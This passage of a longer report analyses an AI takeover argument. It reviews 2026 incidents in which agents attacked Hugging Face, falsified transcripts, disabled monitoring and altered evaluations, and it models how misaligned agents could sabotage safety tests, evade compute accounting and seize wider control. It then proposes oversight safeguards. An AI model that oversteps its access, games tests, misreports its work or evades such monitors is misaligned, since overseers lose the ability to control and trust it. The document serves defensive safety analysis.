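In the first premise of the takeover argument, wanting something only means steadily acting to bring it about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this for days in pursuit of something OpenAI would have refused them, so the premise as worded is true of some systems. But the later premises require a system that would use its compute to take control of a company, and no agent has been documented trying to do so outside artificial scenarios. Someone who assigns the first premise a high probability should therefore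 assign a lower one to a takeover attempt.

Pistillo and colleagues call the year's incidents the first real-world cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people could still contain them, though possibly at great cost. That description fits the Hugging Face attack but is too strong for a tip to police that a spam filter caught.

### When the task is long

The difference between finishing a task and gaining power may shrink as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent would need five hours to obtain extra compute, which would then let it work 20% faster. On a ten-hour task, this would raise the total time to 13.3 hours. The agent would break even on a 30-hour task and save 45 hours on a 300-hour task. An agent whose only goal is to finish the task would therefore have a good reason to take the compute on the 300-hour task, but none on the ten-hour task.

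The same is true of avoiding shutdown. If there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will stop an agent, a ten-hour task has about a 0.4% chance of being interrupted, so the agent has little reason to prevent this. For a 90-day task, the chance is about 60%. An agent strongly motivated to finish that task would gain a lot by making itself hard to stop, even if it had no goals beyond the task.

Some tasks have no natural end. An agent assigned to improve a company's AI research, like the one Stix and colleagues imagine, could always use more compute and would always have a use for control. In practice, its goal would be hard to distinguish from a lasting desire for power.

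A shared project can also outlast the agents working on it. The Hugging Face agents' runs ended at different times, but their messages stayed on the board for others to use, and the project continued. The agent that started the board had a designated successor, which became the main coordinator.

An agent's reason for taking resources or access matters for prevention. A company can repair an impossible task, end a long one or give the agent an honest way to give up. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. These measures should work quite well against the behaviour seen so far, and they are cheap compared with watching every action. They would do little against an agent that wanted power for its own sake, because it would wait for a better opportunity. They also become less useful if companies give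 agents open-ended work, with no clear point at which the agent has succeeded or failed.

### From the spring assessment to the summer attacks

METR published its assessment in May, and less than two months later hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. Their apparent motive for overreaching was the same one METR had found, which was to get through hard tasks.

The main change was in how persistent the agents were and how well they worked together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally and calls the "highly-persistent internal model". Developers want persistence in an agent that works alone for days, but it also makes the agent less likely to stop at a restriction. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability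 would probably not have reached alone. Assessing agents one at a time would not show what they can achieve as a group.

The attack does not clearly contradict METR's view that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Once OpenAI began to investigate, it linked the suspicious activity in its own systems to Hugging Face within a day. But the message board had been running for about 11 days before that, and METR's view does not cover that period because nobody was investigating. Those 11 days are about 264 hours, compared with one hour in the earlier example of strong oversight and 720 hours in the example of weak oversight.

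It is also unclear whether the message board counts as a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched every agent, so each one was running with permission, but nobody had permitted the organisation that the agents formed, and for most of its existence nobody at OpenAI seems to have understood what it was. METR's definition fits badly when people have approved every agent but not what the agents are doing together.

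The Hugging Face attack surprised even people who study these risks professionally. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, describes it as a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Newer models may be less inclined to overreach. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so they might behave better in a real one. They might also have become better at recognising tests. Even if the improvement is real, a company that ran 2.7 times as many agents on similar tasks would see as many harmful actions as before. At OpenAI, agent time per human workday nearly doubled between mid-August and November.

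## From control of one organisation to control of a society

Nobody has documented an AI agent trying to take over a company outside artificial scenarios, so the last two premises of the takeover argument rest on reasoning about what such an agent could do. Here, an AI system controls an organisation when its aims determine what the organisation does and the people in charge can't in practice reverse this. The system could have this control without formal authority, for example if a chief executive kept signing decisions while agents chose the options, supplied the evidence and built the next model.

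### Control from inside an AI company

An agent that does AI research could shape the training of later models so that they share its aims. Pistillo and colleagues mention that it could slow alignment research or corrupt the data from which a model learns what people prefer. It could also distort safety tests so that staff trust a model they shouldn't. Or it could steer decisions, for example by approving safety experiments that waste resources or spending compute on improving its own hacking skills.

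An agent could influence training and tests with little formal authority, because agents already write most of the code at the leading companies. It would need more authority to influence decisions. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish choosing research questions and experiments from authorising costly or hard-to-reverse steps, such as a large training run or a release. Chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still authorise those steps. An agent that wanted the power to do so would have to mislead these people or wait for the company to hand it over.

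### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues describe how influence over training and tests could build up into control. They call the process a "misalignment cycle":

1. A company fails to notice that an agent is misaligned and gives it work on the next model.
2. The agent influences training so that the next model is misaligned in a similar way.
3. The agent sabotages the safety tests, so the company doesn't find out.
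4. The company puts the new model to work on its research with too few safeguards.
5. The new model, which is more capable, does the same to its own successor.

The cycle doesn't require AI systems to improve themselves at explosive speed, although faster progress would leave people less time to interrupt it.

Nobody has observed a complete cycle, though agents have done something like the sabotage in step 3. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research systems in July changed evaluation settings there, but nothing suggests they did it to protect a successor.

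Transferring an aim to its successor is probably the hardest part for the agent. Many other agents and people also work on the training process, and even developers have no reliable way to give a model the aims they want. The agent must also care what its successor wants. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents seemed to want to pass their current task, and a successor with the same aims would not help them do that. A successor could still inherit bad habits by accident, for example from flawed training tasks that nobody repaired. This kind of inheritance takes no skill or planning, but it is less likely to produce models that work together towards a single goal.

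The company's best chance to break the cycle is during safety testing, because one accurate result may be enough. If the tests have a 20% chance of exposing each misaligned model, the chance of at least one exposure over four generations is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. That figure would hold only if the four chances were independent, but they aren't, since the tests may have the same blind spot each time and each new model may be better than the last at recognising a test. The company could raise the 20% by keeping the agents that build a model away from that model's tests and from the summaries that staff read.

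The company can also break the cycle before step 4 by denying a new model access to training code until people have checked the model. This takes time, so a company in a close race might skip it.

### An attempt to put numbers on the cycle

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a mathematical model of this contest. The model divides the work AI systems do to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and correct, and tends to produce more uncooperative work. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AI systems find and fix some of the uncooperative work, while uncooperative systems get better at hiding it.

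A stripped-down version shows how these forces interact. Let *u* be the uncooperative share of the work, *L* the share of cooperative work that leaks, and *f* the share of uncooperative work that people and cooperative systems turn back into cooperative work. If both kinds of work reproduce equally well, then in the next generation

new u = (1 − f) × (u + L × (1 − u)).

The share stops changing when the new *u* equals the old one, which happens at

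u = (1 − f)L / (f + (1 − f)L).

With 10% leakage and 30% of the uncooperative work fixed, *u* settles at 19%. Halving the leakage lowers it to 10%, or fixing 50% instead of 30% lowers it to 9%. If nobody fixes anything, *u* rises to 100% however small the leakage is, because work leaks in only one direction.

EleutherAI's full model also accounts for human labour, the growing difficulty of monitoring and work lost to filtering. Under its central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share would stay just under 10% if leakage were half the estimate, or if uncooperative systems reproduced about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones.

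The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become truer. The assumption matters because in the simplified version of the model, misbehaviour that didn't reproduce at all would settle at 7% instead of 19%. The model also keeps safety effort fixed as the uncooperative share climbs, but real companies do respond, as OpenAI did when it stopped its hacking tests in July. On the other hand, some kinds of misbehaviour might spread much better than average, and EleutherAI finds that this could greatly increase the risk.

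Even an uncooperative share of 25% would not amount to control of a company, because agents that cheat for unrelated reasons could do a quarter of the work badly without ever acting together. The model therefore gives some insight into how a company might lose control of its own research, but very little into whether a single system would gain control.

EleutherAI's plain-language version, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, answers the objection that loss of control is too complicated to model by pointing out that epidemic curves and bank stress tests also reduce complicated systems to a few variables. But epidemiologists can use past outbreaks to estimate how fast a disease spreads, and nobody has comparable data on misbehaviour that reproduces itself. For now, the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for making predictions. Running new tests on old AI models,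 for example, would help show how much the old tests missed. EleutherAI finds some evidence in Anthropic's published model reports that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same AI model.

### What control of one company would give

An AI system that controlled a leading developer would have the developer's weights, chips and money, as well as copies of its models at work in thousands of other organisations. Stix and colleagues suggest that by the time people discovered the problem, millions of copies might be spread across the company and its partners. They then imagine precise, large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

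The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a single AI company could become powerful enough to rival a state. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to repair software flaws as fast as attackers find them. If one company's AI became much better than everyone else's, the police and the armed forces might have to rely on that company for protection. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. Cotra is mainly worried about the company's leaders, but an AI system that controlled the company would have the same options.

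This depends on how quickly a small lead can grow. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that AI methods become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. At that rate, a three-month lead makes a company's methods about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, as in their example of AI-assisted research, the same lead would make them about 1.7 times as efficient. Greenblatt's median guess in early 2025 was that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold or a million-fold in the year after AI fully automates AI research. At 100,000-fold, a three-month lead would make the company's methods about 18 times as efficient. But he also saw a 25% chance that progress would be barely faster than before.

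An 18-fold gain in efficiency lets a company get more AI work from the same chips, but even a gain that large does not give it military power. Somebody still has to build the weapons, or a government has to choose to depend on the company.

### Routes to wider control

Greenblatt has described several ways AI systems that had escaped their developer's control might go on to take over more widely. These ways differ mainly in how much they require besides compute.

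| Route | What it needs besides compute | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, such as weapons nobody else has | Laboratories, materials, and people or robots to run experiments | Far above human |
| Persuasion that quickly gets people to act against their own interests | Contact with people who hold power | Far above human, if it is possible at all |
| An independent base outside the company, followed by an attack that kills most people | Computers elsewhere, supplies, and robots or human helpers to keep industry running | About human, but very fast and well coordinated |
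| Force, using robot armies that states have built | The armies themselves, and a way round their off switches | About human, but very well coordinated |

The routes that need only human-level ability depend most on physical resources. States have not yet built robot armies large enough to conquer a country. Greenblatt himself points out that without robots or helpers to run power stations and chip factories, a system that killed most people would soon stop working.

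The other two routes need much less equipment at the start but far more ability. AI systems have already solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, so abilities far above human level are no longer hypothetical in at least one field. But an AI system could not check a new weapon on a computer, as it can a proof. It would have to test the weapon in the real world, where experiments take time and can attract attention.

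### The UK's hardest hacking test

Breaking into other organisations' computers could help with most of these routes, because it can supply money, information and machines to run on. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it and completed the attack without human help in every run that finished.

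Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress has been very fast. A model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, and that model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

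The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

For a takeover that starts inside a company, the extra access and missing safeguards weaken the comparison less, because an insider already has some access and developers sometimes run internal models without the public safeguards. The lack of defenders is a much bigger problem, because a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice the typical attack.

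A thousand such attacks at $168 each would cost $168,000, about what seven of OpenAI's heaviest internal users can spend in a day. A system that controlled an AI company could therefore easily afford them, but it might not be skilled enough to succeed, at least against the best-protected targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model solved 39% of hard challenges but none in the highest category, "Elite".

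The two sets of tests relate to different parts of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model can meet the threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is still limited in its ability to exploit real systems. AISI's result is better evidence of the ability to carry out a whole attack, and AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

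The result makes it more plausible that an AI system could reach computers outside the company that built it, but provides much less evidence about whether the system could keep control of them. An intruder in an electricity company's network might cause a blackout, but the staff could disconnect the affected machines and restore them from clean copies.

### Why a state might still win

A government can cut off a company's electricity, occupy its buildings and arrest its staff. AI companies use data centres too large to hide. An AI system that openly seized an AI company would therefore probably lose control of it quickly.

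State power is a very good defence against an open seizure of control, but a much weaker one against a system that stays hidden and useful. A government has to know that something is wrong and be willing to act. It might hesitate if hospitals and banks relied on the same model, or if a shutdown would put the country behind a rival. Copies running in other countries would also survive the shutdown.

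Other developers' AI systems are another obstacle. According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, so defenders should have tools nearly as good as the attacker's. She worries that this could change if one company's progress suddenly accelerated. Rival systems might also cooperate. Cotra imagines misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armed forces working together to disempower both governments. They would first have to discover each other's aims and find a reason to trust each other, which would make cooperation much harder than it is among agents from one developer.

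Physical work also takes time. Even with a perfect design, somebody has to order parts, build prototypes and find out why they fail. A system that controlled a rich company could hire people for this without telling them what the work was for, and it could wait. The delay helps defenders only if they know about the threat.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people can limit an AI system's power to change the world even as its capability grows. Organisations usually take years or decades to adapt their habits and rules to a new technology, and they have good reason not to trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable with smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient to failures they didn't foresee.

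The argument that adoption will be slow applies less well to AI companies than to the rest of society. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it. A good record on small tasks is also weak evidence of how a system will behave later if it recognises tests and has a reason to wait. Courts, ministries and electricity companies, however, do change slowly, and many still work largely without AI agents.

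These obstacles make it much harder to take control of a society than of a company. The invented example in the second section gave the last premise a 50% chance of being true if the others were. That figure is far too high for an open seizure by today's systems, but it might not be for a patient system in a society that had come to depend on AI.

### Seizing control and being given it

Greenblatt thinks the most plausible route may be one in which people give AI systems everything they need. The systems cure diseases and help the economy grow, while quietly distorting the research that would show they are misaligned. People keep giving them more factories, robots and authority. By the time the systems' aims conflict with people's, nobody can refuse. This route needs no sudden attack, and slow institutions offer less protection because the systems can wait for them to change.

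A takeover, as defined here, means gaining power that people did not grant and cannot take back. Greenblatt's story still counts, because people who agree because of falsified evidence haven't really granted power. Knowingly giving power to an AI system on the basis of genuine evidence wouldn't be a takeover, although it could be a terrible mistake.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand control of society to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some people at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, let very advanced AI make decisions for it. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits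 Times, 2026).

Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro distinguishes two questions in the dispute: whether machines should govern people, and whether people should let machines do more of their work and make more of the decisions involved in it.

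Delegating tasks can gradually turn into handing over power. A company that lets an agent choose one experiment has only delegated a task, but if agents choose all the experiments, judge the results and recommend which model to release, they come close to running the company, even if no single step looked like a transfer of power. None of the three leaders publicly supports handing over government, yet Altman and Amodei run companies that are automating their own research. Their public statements are less informative than whether a company could still take back a decision it had delegated, and whether the evidence for delegating it came from anyone other than the AI systems that gained from it.

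### Deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control

Losing control of an AI system can mean anything from a nuisance to the end of humanity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the harm. To separate these cases, it defines three degrees of lost control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop.

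| Degree | Meaning | Incidents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion | The police tip, ROME's cryptocurrency mining and probably the break-ins of 2026 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | None that clearly reaches the cost threshold |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | None |

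The $1.4 billion figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of when a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event. The same assessment set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues chose the highest figure and say that none of their boundaries are exact.

By this standard, Pistillo and colleagues are too quick to call the 2026 incidents "bounded". The attack on Hugging Face comes closest, because it involved hundreds of agents and took days to stop, but no published estimate of its cost is near $1.4 billion. All 12 scenarios in the playbook would cost at least $30 billion.

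An AI system that took control of a leading developer could easily cross the threshold. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so a two-week shutdown to regain control would waste about $1.5 billion, not counting any damage elsewhere.

The scale is less helpful for a takeover of society. The playbook excludes human disempowerment because its cost is too uncertain to estimate, and the playbook's example of strict loss of control is extinction. If everyone survived but could never again overrule the AI systems in charge, the takeover would be complete, but it would not clearly fit any of the scale's three degrees.

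## Monitoring and access limits inside the organisation

A company can't reliably tell an AI agent that is seeking power from one that is only trying to finish its task, so it has to limit what either could do. The safeguards below make compute harder to take, misuse easier to notice and control of the company harder to gain. They weaken the later premises of the takeover argument but do little about the first, that a system has a goal its overseers would reject.

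| Safeguard | Premise it mainly weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | The system can use a lot of compute | Staff time spent tracing gaps in the records |
| Planted faults and timed responses | Oversight is too thin | Reviewers' attention |
| Separate identities and narrow permissions | The system can gain control of the organisation | Delays when an agent lacks access it needs |
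| Compute caps | The system can use a lot of compute | Waiting for exceptions |
| No live internet in tests | The system can gain control beyond the organisation | Less realistic tests |
| Two-person approval and reserved decisions | The system can gain control of the organisation | Senior staff's time |
| An insider-risk programme for models | Oversight is too thin | Losing every copy of a suspended model |

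### Matching chip-hours to jobs

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours the hardware could deliver, the chip-hours people approved for particular jobs and the chip-hours those jobs used. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Approved jobs use 2,136,000 of these, and repairs and confirmed idle time account for another 240,000. The remaining 24,000 chip-hours are unexplained. They are only 1% of the total, but they equal 1,000 chips running all day. If those 1,000 chips were GB300s, they could run very roughly 1,000 to 5,000 agents on a leading model.

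A rogue deployment of 300 agents would need only 60 to 300 such chips, or 0.06% to 0.3% of the data centre. Few companies could account for their chip-hours that precisely every day, because chips fail and jobs crash and restart. But a small diversion becomes easier to detect the longer it continues. Suppose the number of chip-hours a company can't account for normally varies by about 4,800 from day to day (one standard deviation). Diverting a hundred chips would add 2,400 chip-hours a day, which wouldn't stand out on any single day. In a 30-day average, the normal variation falls to about 880 chip-hours, so an extra 2,400 would stand out. By then the agent would have used 72,000 chip-hours. Accounting also can't reveal a diversion that began before the company established how many unexplained chip-hours were normal.

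The records are useful only if agents can't alter them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own transcripts and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, so a log on a machine that agents maintain is weak evidence. A log is safer on a separate system, run by separate staff, that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The cloud company's own measurements of electricity and network traffic can provide a further check.

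Accounting for compute should not cost much, because companies already track it to control costs. Sorting jobs by purpose is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that one classifier could label the jobs that people and agents send to a cluster, while another labels agents' logs. A classifier could help reveal misuse inside an approved job, which accounting alone would miss, but only if it examines what the job does as well as its owner's description.

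### What a chip's measurements reveal

Chip telemetry consists of measurements that a chip and its host computer produce, such as how busy the chip is and how much memory and power it uses. Telemetry can show that a supposedly idle chip is working, or that a job approved for eight chips is running on 80. It is much worse at showing what the work is for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Two agents running on the same model would therefore produce almost identical telemetry, even if one was doing its assigned work and the other was planning a break-in.

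The measurements can also be false. According to Monfared and colleagues, today's commercial AI chips keep no tamper-evident record of their use, and anyone with enough control over the host computer can reset or forge the counters. Attestation, a check that a machine is running approved software in isolation from other users, doesn't solve this because it doesn't show how the software uses the chip.

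Monfared and colleagues tested whether timing could provide evidence of how a chip is being used, without having to trust the chip or its host. A separate computer sends the chip a fresh puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer tends to come late. Some puzzles need many calculations at once, some need a long series of steps in strict order, and others are built from matrix multiplication. Another test checks whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower. The researchers describe the results as rough indicators of use, not proof.

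Inside a company, timing tests would be most useful for checking chips that the records list as idle. Suppose an agent was secretly using 60 of these. If the company tested a random 1% of its idle chips each day, it would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the 60 on any given day and a 98.5% chance within a week, assuming the test always recognises a busy chip. The tests use some power and chip time, but at one minute each they would take up very little of the data centre's capacity. Their main weakness is that companies are short of chips and leave few idle. An agent that wanted compute would be more likely to find it inside an approved job, where the chip is expected to be busy.

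### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A company knows how many problems its monitors flag but not how many they miss. It can estimate the second number by planting faults in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people backing them up. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images to measure how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the regulator knows, or face sanctions.

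In an AI company, the planted fault might be a code change with a hidden security flaw. This is riskier in one respect than the airport test, which uses harmless images of guns, because a missed flaw could end up in working software. A few trusted people would therefore need a list of the planted faults, kept where AI agents can't read it, so that they could remove any that got through.

Suppose a company plants 200 faults and its monitors flag 180. Automated filters pass 120 of these on to people, who recognise 90 as real problems. Testing the monitors alone would give a catch rate of 90%, but the whole system misses 110 of the 200 faults, or 55%. The filters lost 60 faults and the monitors lost 20, so the filters have more room for improvement.

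Testing human reviewers takes up their time, which is the company's scarcest resource. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, testing reviewers with five planted faults a week would take up a tenth of their work, and showing them 120 would take 24 weeks. The company could finish sooner by hiring more reviewers, or by testing heavily for a short time and accepting that reviewers would get through fewer real cases.

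The result will probably be too optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues note that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The company also has to invent the faults, so it is likely to plant the kinds its staff have already thought of. Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding version in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of the company's working environment. The system may find approaches that its testers did not, but the experiment does not measure how often an agent would attempt sabotage without instructions.

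Real defects provide a useful check on these tests. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling agents' code and analyses, recording how closely people reviewed each sample, and tracking the defects found later. If reviewed code turned out to have as many serious defects as unreviewed code, the review would be achieving very little. People probably review the riskiest code most closely, so the comparison has to allow for that. It also takes months and can't count defects that nobody finds.

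### From a flag to a fix

How quickly a company responds matters as much as how much it catches. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from the agent's act to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. In the case OpenAI disclosed, almost all the delay came between review and fix, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that staff are expected either to dismiss a flag or to pause the agent within 30 minutes, but that many cases take much longer. Pausing is a sensible first step because it is easy to undo. A company that lets the reviewer on duty pause any agent without first finding a manager loses a little work to false flags, but it avoids hours of misuse when a flag is real.

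The time from flag to review could grow very quickly in an emergency. If reviewers had 5,000 flags to clear and got through 50 a week, the last would wait 100 weeks. If they took the flags in random order, the average serious case would wait about 50 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in review times as an alarm.

The backlog need not take 100 weeks to clear. If each review took half an hour, 5,000 reviews would take 2,500 hours, or one working week for 63 people. A company with thousands of employees could assign 63 of them for a week if it had trained them beforehand and given them access to the transcripts. It could also pause every agent connected with the incident until the reviews were finished, which would interrupt their work but prevent further harm in the meantime.

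A company under pressure might instead let AI systems resolve the flags. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately, because otherwise a falling response time could mean that people had stopped reviewing the flags.

### Identities and permissions

An agent that works through an engineer's account leaves records that look like the engineer's. If each agent has its own identity, the company can see which agent did what, and can cut off one agent without locking out a person or stopping other agents. The identity should also record who or what started the agent, so the company can trace a group of subagents back to a single request.

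A separate identity also lets the company give each agent only the permissions its task needs. The Anthropic agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster had apparently meant to delete only its own. If its permissions had covered only those jobs, the mistake would have done little damage, even if no one was monitoring it. Permission to weaken oversight is especially dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that some of its agents launched deployments with monitoring turned off. No agent should be able to do this without a person's approval.

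Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. The list would cover things like changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. They warn that practice may not match the list, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without much thought. A company could check this by counting exceptions. If it grants 95% of requests for extra access, the list shows the limits it intended rather than those it enforces.

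Narrow permissions slow agents down. An agent that repairs a cluster often can't know in advance which machines it will have to inspect, and an engineer who has to approve 40 requests in an afternoon will be tempted to approve everything at once. Access that expires when the task ends is a reasonable compromise, as long as somebody checks that it does expire.

A skilled agent may also be able to break through access limits. The Hugging Face agents used login details that other people had left exposed, and the best models can now take over a well-secured simulated network for a median cost of $168. Permissions are therefore a weaker barrier than they were a year ago. They still help against agents that overreach only when it is easy. They also force a more determined agent to do something a monitor can distinguish from normal work, such as attacking the server that holds a file instead of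 just opening the file.

Stix and colleagues also propose limiting people's access through tiers that determine who can use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, based on need and possibly on security clearance. This is one of the few measures here that would also hinder an executive or a spy. Under their proposal, a dedicated board and team would enforce the rules. A research manager whose project depends on an exception is poorly placed to decide whether to grant it.

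### Capping compute

A compute cap limits how many chips an agent can use without a person's approval. The most that an agent could take before anyone stopped it is then

chip-hours = cap × hours until discovery.

With a cap of 64 chips, an agent could use 4,608 chip-hours during a 72-hour delay and 384 during a six-hour delay. If a reviewer paused the agent within 30 minutes, it could use at most 32. Halving the cap reduces the total as much as halving the delay, so a company can choose whichever is cheaper.

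If 64 GB300s run between 64 and 320 agents, they provide 4,608 to 23,040 agent-hours in 72 hours, and 384 to 1,920 in six hours. OpenAI's agents needed about 5,000 agent-hours to settle the Euler problem. A 72-hour delay would therefore leave time for a serious piece of research or hacking, but a six-hour delay probably would not.

The cap must apply to all of an agent's jobs together, including those of any subagents it starts. If the cap applied to each job separately, an agent could run 100 jobs of 64 chips each, using 6,400 chips at once. Even if the company stopped it after six hours, it would have used 38,400 chip-hours, more than eight times as much as an agent capped at 64 chips in total could use in 72 hours.

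Groups of agents are harder to limit. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. If each had been allowed 64 chips, together they could have used 76,800 without any agent exceeding its own limit. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to measure the compute that agents can allocate at their own discretion, both individually and "in groups able to coordinate". A company can cap the total for each project, or for all agents running on the same model, but it may not know which agents are in contact. The safest approach is to limit the total discretionary compute of all agents, but this also restricts legitimate work the most.

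A cap on compute is particularly useful against an agent trying to build its own successor, since that takes experiments as well as thinking. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than it does today. By the same reasoning, a strict cap would also slow down a company's legitimate research. The company could reduce this slowdown by giving most agents a low cap and letting people raise it for particular jobs, but the limit would then be only as secure as the process for raising it.

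### Cutting off the internet

In October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes it much harder for a model under test to harm outsiders or to reach computers where it could keep working after the test.

The suspension makes some research harder. A model may behave differently offline, so researchers learn less from offline tests about how it would treat real websites. Some tasks, such as finding current information, make little sense without internet access. Researchers can replace the live web with a stored copy, as OpenAI did for the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but a stored copy has no forms that reach the police and no servers that belong to someone else. A model that notices this may conclude that its actions have no real consequences.

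The suspension could also fail the way the earlier tests did, when somebody left internet access open by mistake. A rule against internet access therefore needs a technical block, and somebody has to test the block. A short program that tries to reach an outside address before each run, and cancels the run if it gets through, would take almost no effort and would catch a simple configuration error. It wouldn't catch a connection that opens later, so the company would still need to watch outgoing traffic, as Alibaba Cloud's firewall did.

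The suspension doesn't apply to agents' ordinary work. Research and engineering agents often need online documentation and software packages, and cutting them off would be far more disruptive than cutting off tests. A company could instead allow access to a short list of approved sites. The list needs regular maintenance, and each approved site gives an agent a possible way out.

### Decisions kept for people

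Some actions are so costly or hard to reverse that a company might never let an agent authorise them. Pistillo and colleagues give examples such as:

- starting an expensive pretraining run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- pausing or continuing development on safety grounds
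- retiring or replacing a model.

No leading company has yet published a full list of decisions it will keep for people, but such a list would mostly describe what these companies already do. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents choose research experiments, cites METR's finding from early 2026 that none of the four companies METR studied appeared to rely on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The test also found that agents are worse at judging their own proposals than at making them, which is a practical reason to keep people in charge of these choices for now. Companies would give up little by adopting the list today but more as agents improve, so they have good reason to adopt it early.

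A company can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as copying model weights or starting a very large run, so that one deceived, careless or dishonest person can't allow them alone. Both people must give their approval through devices and accounts that agents don't control, or an agent could supply one of the approvals itself. If 20 such requests arrived each week and each took two people half an hour, the rule would take 20 hours of staff time a week, but applying it to every action an agent takes would be unworkable.

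A second approver helps only if they judge independently. Suppose each approver notices half of all dangerous requests. Two people who investigate separately would stop 75% of them. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same requests, and the company may stop little more than 50%. Agents already write many of the summaries that staff read, so the second approval could easily become a formality.

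Pistillo and colleagues propose testing approvals the same way as reviews, by planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people reject. They also propose that companies report every time an agent makes a decision the company had reserved for people.

### When people follow the agent

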